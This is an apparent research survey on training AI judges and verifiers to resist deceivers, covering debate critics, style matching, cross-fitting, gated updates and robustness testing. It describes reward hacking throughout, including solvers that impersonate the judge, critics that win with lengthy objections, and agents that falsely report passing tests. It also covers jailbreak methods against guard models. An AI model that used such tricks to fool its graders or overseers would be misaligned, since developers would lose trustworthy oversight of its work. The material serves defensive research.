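An exploiter in a game often learns only at the end whether it won. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give it feedback after every move by using the main agent's own estimate of its prospects. If the main agent expects to do badly after a move, the exploiter earns more reward. For every move except the last, the reward is

R − αγ maxₐ Q(s′, a),

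where R is the game's own reward and Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of how well it will do from the new position s′ if it takes action a. The discount γ gives later rewards slightly less weight, and α controls how much the estimate counts.

Bairamian and colleagues tested the new method in the fighting game *For Honor*, in a league with one main agent and one main exploiter. An exploiter counted as finished when it won 85% of its fights against a frozen main agent. The new method produced 11 finished exploiters in each of three 24-hour runs. Hand-designed rewards produced at most nine, and the win-or-loss reward alone produced fewer. In a run of about 100 hours, the new method produced 16 exploiters and the win-or-loss reward produced 13.

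The better exploiters also seem to have improved the main agent. Bairamian and colleagues matched the best main agents from the two versions of the league in 1,000 duels, and the one trained against Minimax Exploiters won 80% against the one trained against ordinary exploiters. They describe the method as data-efficient, but they compared exploiters after equal training time, not equal amounts of data, so their results show that it saves time.

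The method needs access to the main agent's estimates, which can be wrong. In Connect 4, an agent that relied entirely on its opponent's imperfect evaluation lost most of its games, while one that gave the evaluation a small weight learned faster than usual.

A judge league may gain less from this method, because deceivers usually train on the judge's score already, which carries more information than an acceptance or rejection. The method could help more with long arguments, where the judge could score each step. But a deceiver that followed those scores too closely might abandon an argument that looks weak at first but would have fooled the judge by the end.

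## Can simpler measures do the same work?

An opponent pool makes a tell less useful by adding deceivers that lack it, but each new deceiver requires computing time and labels. Researchers have also tried four measures that are more direct. They froze the judge and added a debating opponent, made honest and deceptive answers alike in style, trained the judge on arguments about examples that were new to the debater, or updated the judge less often. None of these experiments tested its measure against an opponent pool, so the comparisons below rest partly on reasoning about how each measure works.

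### A fixed judge and a debating opponent

Freezing the judge prevents it from learning the habits that give a deceiver away, but the model it grades can still learn to exploit its errors. A debating opponent can reduce this risk by pointing out mistakes before the judge decides.

Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model played both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which challenged it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers never updated the judge, and in the main experiments they used the known answers only to measure results.

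Without a critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because developers without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

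The solver that trained without a critic learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The solver that faced a critic did not learn to do this. Part of the difference may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate. Accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to the blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Wells and colleagues, who reported their results on LessWrong in 2026, had a similar problem. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B debaters on easier mathematics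 problems, again with a fixed judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their solver became more accurate while their critic learned to win with spurious objections.

A frozen judge stays biased toward long critiques, and it may also ignore good ones. In a separate test, DeepMind trained only the critic, using known answers. The critic learned to give the right verdict reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so itself, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict.

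It is less clear whether the critic needs training at all. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its results on LessWrong in 2026, found instead that an untrained critic was enough on most questions. It didn't train any models. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, then had a fixed judge score the resulting debates. It used these scores to calculate what would happen if each side submitted the best of n samples. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

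(r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n.

The top solution of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. Raising n therefore simulates stronger training against the judge.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, on 28 questions about coding, grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the coding questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most effective critiques made no clear difference on any kind of question, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit. A rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy on coding and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

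The two results may differ because best-of-n can only choose among answers a model already writes. Reinforcement learning can find a trick that works on almost every question, such as impersonating the judge, and a critic that never changes may not be able to counter it. Arcadia Alignment notes that its method can't detect tricks that carry over between questions.

Unlike a judge trained on an opponent pool, a fixed judge with a critic needs no labels and can't specialize in its opponents or forget old ones. But training against a pool can correct the judge's own errors, while a fixed judge remains just as easy to fool whenever the critic misses a mistake.

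### Making honest and deceptive answers alike

A tell helps a judge only if it is more common in false answers than in true ones. Suppose researchers edit the training answers in the earlier two-feature example so that the closing phrase is spread more evenly between true and false answers, while the reasoning check is still right 80% of the time. The table shows how a judge that weighs both features perfectly would treat a new deceiver that never uses the phrase.

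| False / true answers with the phrase | Loss reduction from the phrase alone | New deceiver's false answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 0% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.37 | 0% |
| 70% / 30% | 0.08 | 80% |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 80% |

The reasoning check alone reduces the loss by 0.19. Its verdict outweighs the phrase once the phrase appears in fewer than 80% of false answers and more than 20% of true ones. True and false answers therefore don't have to match perfectly in style, as long as the phrase becomes weaker evidence than the check.

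One way to make the styles more alike is to change the deceiver's reward. Kirchner and colleagues compared two rewards for their sneaky prover. The original reward first adjusts each solution's score by subtracting the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution with a below-average score gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. Above the average, a wrong solution gets its adjusted score and a correct one gets the negative of its adjusted score. The alternative reward gives any wrong solution the judge's raw score and any correct one −2. The scores in this example are invented and have an average of 1.

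| Sneaky prover's solution | Judge's score | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and convincing | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Correct and convincing | 4 | −3 | −2 |

The alternative reward gives an unconvincing prover a point just for being wrong, so the prover can settle into whatever style makes wrong answers easiest to produce. The original reward gives it nothing for a wrong answer unless the answer is also convincing, which pushes it towards the features that earn the helpful prover high scores from the same judge.

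Under the alternative reward, the two provers stayed easy to tell apart and the judge became less robust for several rounds, even though it was training on a pool of past provers. A pool may therefore not be enough when honest and deceptive answers have distinct styles, although Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned the pool for this reward. Even the original reward doesn't measure style directly, so the provers could still differ in features that don't affect the judge's score.

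Researchers can also match the style and length limits of the right and wrong arguments in the training examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Cues*, built ScamCourt, a system in which a prosecution and a defence argue over whether a YouTube video is a scam. For each training video, GPT-5.5 wrote misleading arguments for the wrong side, then rewrote the case for the right side in a similar style, with the same limits of 180 words and five citations. The prosecution always argues that the video is a scam, so when the styles match, its manner of arguing doesn't reveal whether it is right. Wang and colleagues did not test a judge trained without the rewritten arguments, so the benefit of this step is unknown.

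Rewriting could also give the judge a new stylistic cue if the rewriting model leaves traces in only one side's arguments. Some differences in style are real evidence. If false arguments tend to be vague because there is nothing solid to cite, making every argument equally specific would remove a useful warning sign.

If all the available deceivers share a stylistic habit that gives them away, style matching can hide it, while training against more of them can't. But a pool can include more kinds of error than any one deceiver makes. Changing the style of one deceiver's answers adds no new kinds of error, so the judge would get no practice at catching the others.

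### Cross-fitting

A debater may argue differently about examples it trained on. For instance, it may have memorized the best quotation for a familiar video but choose a weaker one for a new video. A judge trained only on the familiar examples could learn to trust the debater's quotations too much. Cross-fitting prevents this by having each debater write only about examples it did not train on.

ScamCourt divides its 5,290 training videos into two groups. A debater trained on the first group writes debates about the second, and another debater does the reverse. The judge trains on these debates along with GPT-5.5's arguments, and also sees a quarter of the videos without a debate. A final debater, trained on all the videos, argues at test time.

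Wang and colleagues tested two base models on 1,324 new videos. They compared each ScamCourt judge with an ordinary classifier trained on the same training videos without debates. "Look-alikes" are 543 harmless videos with features that might suggest a scam. The last two columns show how often a misleading argument reversed a verdict that was correct without it, first when the judge saw only that argument and then when it saw a full exchange between both sides.

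| Judge | Accuracy | Look-alikes wrongly flagged | Misled by one argument | Misled by full exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL classifier | 92.7% | 7.6% | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL with ScamCourt | 93.4% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| GLM-4.1V classifier | 92.9% | 5.9% | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4.1V with ScamCourt | 94.4% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

The ScamCourt judges were much harder to mislead, but GPT-5.5 wrote both the misleading test arguments and many of the arguments in the judges' training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with how GPT-5.5 argues. Using test arguments from a writer not represented in the training data would have made this a better test of specialization.

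Wang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using the Qwen3-VL model. Without a debate at test time, accuracy was almost unchanged at 93.3%, but the judge wrongly flagged 6.1% of look-alikes instead of 4.4%. When they removed the debate training as well, the results matched the ordinary classifier's. They did not test debate training without cross-fitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether cross-fitting helped.

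The prover-verifier game already used a simpler version of this idea. Kirchner and colleagues split the problems between the judge and the provers, so the judge saw only solutions to problems the provers had not trained on. Cross-fitting gives the same protection but lets the judge use every example. In ScamCourt, it requires two extra debaters, each trained on half the data, which roughly doubles the debater training.

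An opponent pool doesn't provide this protection if its deceivers write about the problems they trained on. But cross-fitting doesn't vary the opponent much. Its two debaters start from the same base model and learn from the same teacher, so they probably share most of the habits that give them away. A judge could specialize in those habits even though each debater wrote only about examples that were new to it.

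### Slower or gated judge updates

If a judge learns too quickly, the deceiver can be left with no successes to learn from. To guard against this, Beigi and colleagues used gated updates, in which the judge (the Auditor) learned only while the deceiver (the Hacker) was fooling it.

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, used gated updates to train a model that plays chords along with a live melody. When they rewarded it only for harmony and for following a few rules, it tended to repeat simple chords. They therefore added a judge that estimates the probability D that a chord sequence came from real music. The model's additional reward is

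−ln(1 − D).

For the first 200 training steps, Wu and colleagues updated the judge once for every five updates of the music model. After that, they updated it only when the average additional reward over the last three steps was above 1. A single sequence reaches that level when the judge gives it a 63% chance of being real. The judge received 40 updates in the first 200 steps and 27 in the remaining 800.

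The judge's reward restored much of the lost variety without reducing harmony. The table gives results on test melodies, averaged over three training runs. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belonged to the chord, and diversity is the effective number of distinct chord patterns.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Without the judge | 47.7% | 20.9 |
| With the gated judge | 49.7% | 25.5 |

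Wu and colleagues varied the reward weights, the learning algorithm and the judge's input, but they did not compare the gate with regular updates. The results therefore show that adding a judge helped, but not whether gating its updates did. Telling generated music from real music is also an easier task than judging truth.

In one variation, the judge saw the melody as well as the chords. This lowered diversity from 26.6 to 23.5 in a single comparison, and harmony fell too. Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra information gave the judge an easier shortcut by helping it memorize particular training pairs.

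Gating prevents the judge from getting so far ahead that its opponent stops learning. A pool could make that problem worse by making the judge stronger. But gating doesn't prevent specialization. A judge that catches 99% of false answers by their closing phrase appears to be doing well, so gating pauses its training. Training resumes only after the deceiver drops the phrase, and the judge may then learn to rely on another superficial cue. Each update in the music experiment also used only the current model's output, so the judge had no protection against forgetting old opponents.

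### Combining them with an opponent pool

When labels are available, training can combine a pool with style matching and separate training problems. Kirchner and colleagues used all three, and Kim and Lee did the same on a smaller scale. Kim and Lee divided 16,000 problems equally between the translators and the judge. They also changed the style reward so that the faithful translator lost reward for making a wrong answer from the solver unusually convincing. This removes an incentive for the faithful translator to practise the deceiver's skill. Neither experiment tested training without the pool or without the separate problems, so we don't know how much each contributed.

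Cross-fitting could replace the fixed division of problems when labels are scarce. Each round would need two deceivers, each trained on half the problems, and both would go into the pool. Each would then write answers only to the half it had not trained on. With a fixed division, one deceiver per round is enough, but the judge never trains on the deceiver's half of the problems.

To work with a pool, the gate should open when any deceiver in the pool fools the judge too often. Suppose the current deceiver fools the judge 2% of the time, but an older one fools it 30% of the time. A gate that measures only the current deceiver would stay closed while the judge got worse at catching the older one.

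A fixed judge can still benefit from a pool of opponents if it trains against them first. Researchers could add the pool to the first stage of Radhakrishnan's plan, before they freeze the judge, and add a critic to the second stage. The pool should include solvers that write false answers and critics that win with long or emphatic objections. DeepMind suggests that a stronger judge might allow fuller debate without such exploitation, so a judge trained this way might not need such tight word limits.

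## How can one tell whether a judge tracks truth, and where does it still fail?

A judge's training score doesn't show whether the judge checks answers or recognizes the deceivers that wrote them. To find out, researchers can freeze the judge and run several tests, each of which can catch a failure the others miss.

| Test | Failure it can reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play matrix | Forgetting, and reliance on a training partner's tells | Covers only the deceivers in the table |
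| Leaving a family of deceivers out of training | Reliance on tells that the other families share | The next new family may differ more |
| Deceiver from another base model | Reliance on tells that come from the base model | Two base models may share weaknesses |
| Fresh deceivers trained against the frozen judge | Errors that a new search can find | Covers only that training procedure |
| Honest answers in deceivers' styles | Judging by style | Covers only the styles that someone copied |

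### Every judge against every deceiver

In this invented cross-play matrix, each row is a judge, and the middle columns give the share of each deceiver's false answers that that judge accepts.

| Judge trained against | Deceiver A | Deceiver B | Deceiver C | Honest answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 60% | 55% | 5% |
| B | 58% | 4% | 62% | 5% |
| C | 57% | 61% | 4% | 5% |
| A and B | 5% | 6% | 50% | 6% |

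The first three judges have specialized, as Vinitsky and colleagues' robots did when trained with one adversary. The last judge looks robust until it is tested against C. The final column would show whether a judge rejects everything.

Pahwa and colleagues ran part of such a matrix with guard models, which block harmful requests. Their fully trained attacker succeeded 27.8% of the time against WildGuard, an existing guard, 18.6% against a guard trained on a frozen attacker, and 9.3% against the guard it had trained alongside. Its success against WildGuard shows that the 9.3% doesn't just reflect a weak attack. But the co-trained guard had the advantage of having trained against this attacker. A fairer test used 320 harmful requests held out from a public benchmark, where attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time without a guard and 7.2% with the co-trained one.

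### Unfamiliar families and other base models

To test a judge on an unfamiliar family of deceivers, researchers train it on every family except one, then test it on the one left out. Repeating this for each family shows which ones the others don't prepare the judge for. This requires a separate training run for each family.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) taught a language model to refuse harmful requests by training it alongside an attacker, then tested it on attack methods not used in training. Among these methods, PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, while GCG searches for strings of characters that may look like nonsense. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

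| Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam, another self-play method | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Co-trained with an attacker | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

Co-training helped against all three attacks (GCG, PAIR and TAP), but it helped most against the readable prompts that PAIR and TAP produce, which were its main target. Self-RedTeam did slightly better than co-training against GCG. Testing with only PAIR and TAP would have made the co-trained model look more robust than it was, so researchers should test with attack families that differ in how they work.

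Even a family of deceivers left out of the training pool may share a telltale sign of lying with those in it if they all started from the same base model. Testing the judge against a deceiver from another base model, like Man and colleagues' held-out attacker, reduces this risk. That deceiver should first fool some other judge at a known rate. Otherwise, the judge being tested could pass just because the deceiver was bad at lying.

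### What 30 failed attacks prove

Old falsehoods are a weak test of a judge because the models trying to deceive it improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% once the generator got stronger. They suspect that tests on fixed answers understate how many errors a model in training could exploit, though nobody has measured this directly.

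A stronger test trains new deceivers against the frozen judge. Researchers decide in advance how long each one trains and what counts as success, for instance getting the judge to accept half of its false answers. Suppose they train 30 deceivers from different random seeds and none succeeds. If the procedure produces a successful deceiver with probability p, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound

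p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

| Fresh deceivers, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One success among the 30 would raise the bound to about 15%. Even at a success rate of 9.5%, someone who trained seven deceivers would have a 50% chance of producing at least one that works.

The calculation treats each deceiver as one trial, however many answers it writes. If each of the 30 writes 1,000 false answers, there are still only 30 trials, because a deceiver that finds a trick can use it in all 1,000. The bound also assumes that the runs are independent draws from one procedure, so it does not cover deceivers that train for longer, receive a different reward or start from another model. Kirchner and colleagues' failed attacks, for example, stopped at 8,000 steps.

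What a deceiver finds also depends on where it starts. One that starts from a known attack may quickly find a variation on it, while one that starts from an early checkpoint is more likely to find something new. A good test would include both, with a separate bound for each.

### Honest answers in a deceiver's style

The tests so far use new falsehoods. Researchers can also separate style from truth by rewriting honest answers in the deceivers' styles and false answers in the style of honest ones. The table gives invented acceptance rates for two judges.

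| Answer | Judge that relies on style | Judge that checks reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| True, honest style | 95% | 85% |
| True, deceiver's style | 15% | 80% |
| False, honest style | 85% | 25% |
| False, deceiver's style | 5% | 20% |

The judge that relies on style is right on 95% of the ordinary answers, shown in the first and last rows, but on 15% of the rewritten ones. The other judge is right on 82.5% and 77.5%. Changing an answer's style moves the style-reliant judge's acceptance rate by 80 points, while changing whether the answer is correct moves it by 10.

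Someone has to check the rewritten answers, because rewording can introduce an error, remove one, or leave traces of its own. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) had a model write wrong answers to mathematics problems. They told it to match the correct solution's format and leave out anything that stood out, such as extra remarks in brackets. They also ruled out absurd results, such as a negative height, which a judge could reject without following the working.

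### How much does honesty pay?

When a judge supplies rewards, developers also need to know whether a model earns more by telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure this with the agent score difference. They run the same question twice, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. If p_T is the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p_F the probability it gives the false answer in the second, the measure is

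ln p_T − ln p_F.

If the judge assigns probability 0.8 to the honest agent's claim and 0.6 to the lying agent's, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

A judge can be accurate without giving the agent any incentive to argue for the right answer. In a small trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge that believed whatever it argued would be right equally often while providing no oversight. That judge's agent score difference would be zero, because the agent would score just as well by arguing for a wrong answer.

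Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several arrangements on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a squared-error version of the measure, which equals 2(p_T − p_F) and ranges from −2 to 2.

| What the judge hears | Average agent score difference |
|---|---|
| A debate between two agents | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Nothing | 1.24 |
| One agent's argument | 1.23 |
| One agent that it can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |

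Debate gave honesty the largest advantage, but only slightly larger than with a judge that heard nothing. Letting the judge question a single agent was far worse, apparently because the agent had more chances to mislead it. These agents lied because they were prompted to, and a deceiver trained against the judge might lie much better, so these results probably overstate how well every arrangement that uses an agent works.

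These measures are also averages, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too. Suppose a judge gives honest answers a probability of 0.9 and three deceivers' false answers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.95. Measured as the difference in natural log probability, honesty's advantage is 2.20, 1.50 and −0.05. The average is 1.22, but the lowest figure matters more, because a model that learns the third deceiver's method scores higher by lying.

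### Robots that fell to new opponents

No published experiment has put a judge of truth through all of these tests. Researchers have trained new opponents against hardened systems in robot control and the board game Go, and the new opponents usually won.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated humanoid robots that had already trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while one trained against the runner after the runner had stopped learning won 86%, with less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. This blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

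The runner lost because it could see the adversarial blocker. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position, the runner beat the same adversary 99% of the time. Blockers that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of games against the normal runner, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat it. Similarly, a judge that copes with odd but unoptimized answers may still fail against a trained deceiver.

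Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against this adversary, and the adversary's win rate dropped to about 10%. But new adversaries trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had originally. Mixing ordinary opponents into the retraining didn't prevent this. The new adversaries had to trip the runner by lying in its way, so the retraining seemed to fix the original confusion. Gleave and colleagues hoped that continually adding new opponents to the pool would protect against a wider range of attacks.

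*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on its main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339. An attacker trained from scratch then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of that attacker's successes.

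### Go programs after nine rounds of retraining

In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues published an attack that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. An amateur can avoid the trap by capturing the small group first.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove this weakness through training. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and its training data still included games from earlier rounds. A new adversary then trained against the resulting program. With moderate search, the final program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against.

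They also attacked a program built on a transformer, a different kind of neural network, and KataGo's official versions, whose developer had added ring positions to the training games. The table gives the results of new adversaries. Visits measure how much the program searches before each move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

| Program | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
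|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row is a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The others are variations on the ring that look much alike to people, but what the program learned about one ring did not carry over reliably to the next. The retraining also made the program weaker overall, and the original KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66% of games at equal search.

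These results also show that one failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. At 4,096 visits, one new adversary beat the nine-round program only 4% of the time, while another won 59%. Tseng and colleagues noticed the same problem within the nine rounds. Three of the programs looked robust because their own adversaries did poorly, but the last adversary in the series beat all of them.

Go should be an easier setting than judging truth, because the rules decide who won. However, Tseng and colleagues trained one line of adversaries, each continuing from the last, and did not test a population or a league. They suggest policy-space response oracles as one way to find and remove such weaknesses automatically.

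Changing the network's architecture has helped against the original attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with conventional ones. In 720 games that began from ring positions, the original adversary beat their program 24% of the time, compared with 70% against a conventional network. They did not train a new adversary against it, the test that every program in Tseng and colleagues' study failed. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026. The project reports that transformers are stronger and more efficient, but it has not announced results against new adversaries.

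### Three limits that more opponents cannot remove

**The whole pool misses some errors.** Suppose a judge has 200 exploitable errors and each deceiver has a 1% chance of finding each one. The probability that 100 deceivers all miss a given error is 0.99^100, or 37%, so about 73 errors remain. A fresh deceiver would then have a 52% chance of finding at least one. After 300 deceivers, about 10 errors would remain and that chance would fall to 9%. This example is optimistic because it assumes that every discovered error gets fully repaired. In Go, repairs often covered only the variation that the adversary had used. Rarer errors, which each deceiver is less likely to find, would also survive much longer.

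**Deceivers from one base model can share its blind spots.** A pool of such deceivers may never produce a kind of falsehood that the base model doesn't think of or can't write well. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the ring weakness arose this way, since a program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning. Adding more copies would not have helped. Using another base model is a partial remedy, but it is hard to guarantee that its blind spots are independent of the first model's. The original ring attack also worked against several Go programs from other teams, and it beat the transformer in 2.5% of games without further training. Language models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may share blind spots too.

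**Some falsehoods leave no evidence in what the judge reads.** An agent might report that it ran 40 tests and all of them passed. The sentence reads the same whether or not it is true, so the judge needs other evidence to check it, and practice against more deceivers would not help. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that grades the agent's work again and compares the agent's claim of success with the new verdict. It doesn't use the score already on record because a mismatch with that score could come from a grading mistake instead of a lie. The judge also receives the grader's messages and a summary of what the agent did. If the system can't verify a pass, it marks the pass as unconfirmed.

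### Is it enough to make the judge harder to fool?

A judge can be useful even if it can eventually be exploited. Suppose a model needs 2,000 training steps to find an exploit in an ordinary judge and 20,000 to find one in a hardened judge. If developers train the model for 5,000 steps, it will find an exploit in the ordinary judge but not in the hardened one. The same reasoning applies to an outside attacker with a limited budget. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go study by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the defences made attacks on the programs harder to execute, even though they were incomplete.

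Tseng and colleagues define this kind of robustness as the smallest amount of compute that could train an adversary to win a given share of games. A successful attack shows that this amount is no higher than the compute it used, but failed attacks don't establish a minimum, because a better method might succeed with less. Developers who rely on a figure like 20,000 steps should therefore leave a wide margin and measure again when they train a more capable model.

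How much extra effort an attack takes can also depend on how the judge is used. One new adversary beat the nine-round program in over 60% of games at 256 visits per move after about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor, less than the original attack had needed to learn to exploit the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, it still won only 4% of games after 1,401 days. The retraining made this attack require much more computing only when the program searched longer before moving. A hardened judge might similarly need time to reason before each verdict, which would add to the computing needed to score every answer.

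An exploit can be easy to copy even if it was hard to find. A human expert learned to reproduce several of the Go attacks by hand. If a trick that fools a judge became public, or ended up in another model's training data, the next model could use it without repeating the search. Making exploits harder to find therefore protects a judge best when its developers can notice a new exploit and retrain the judge before it spreads.
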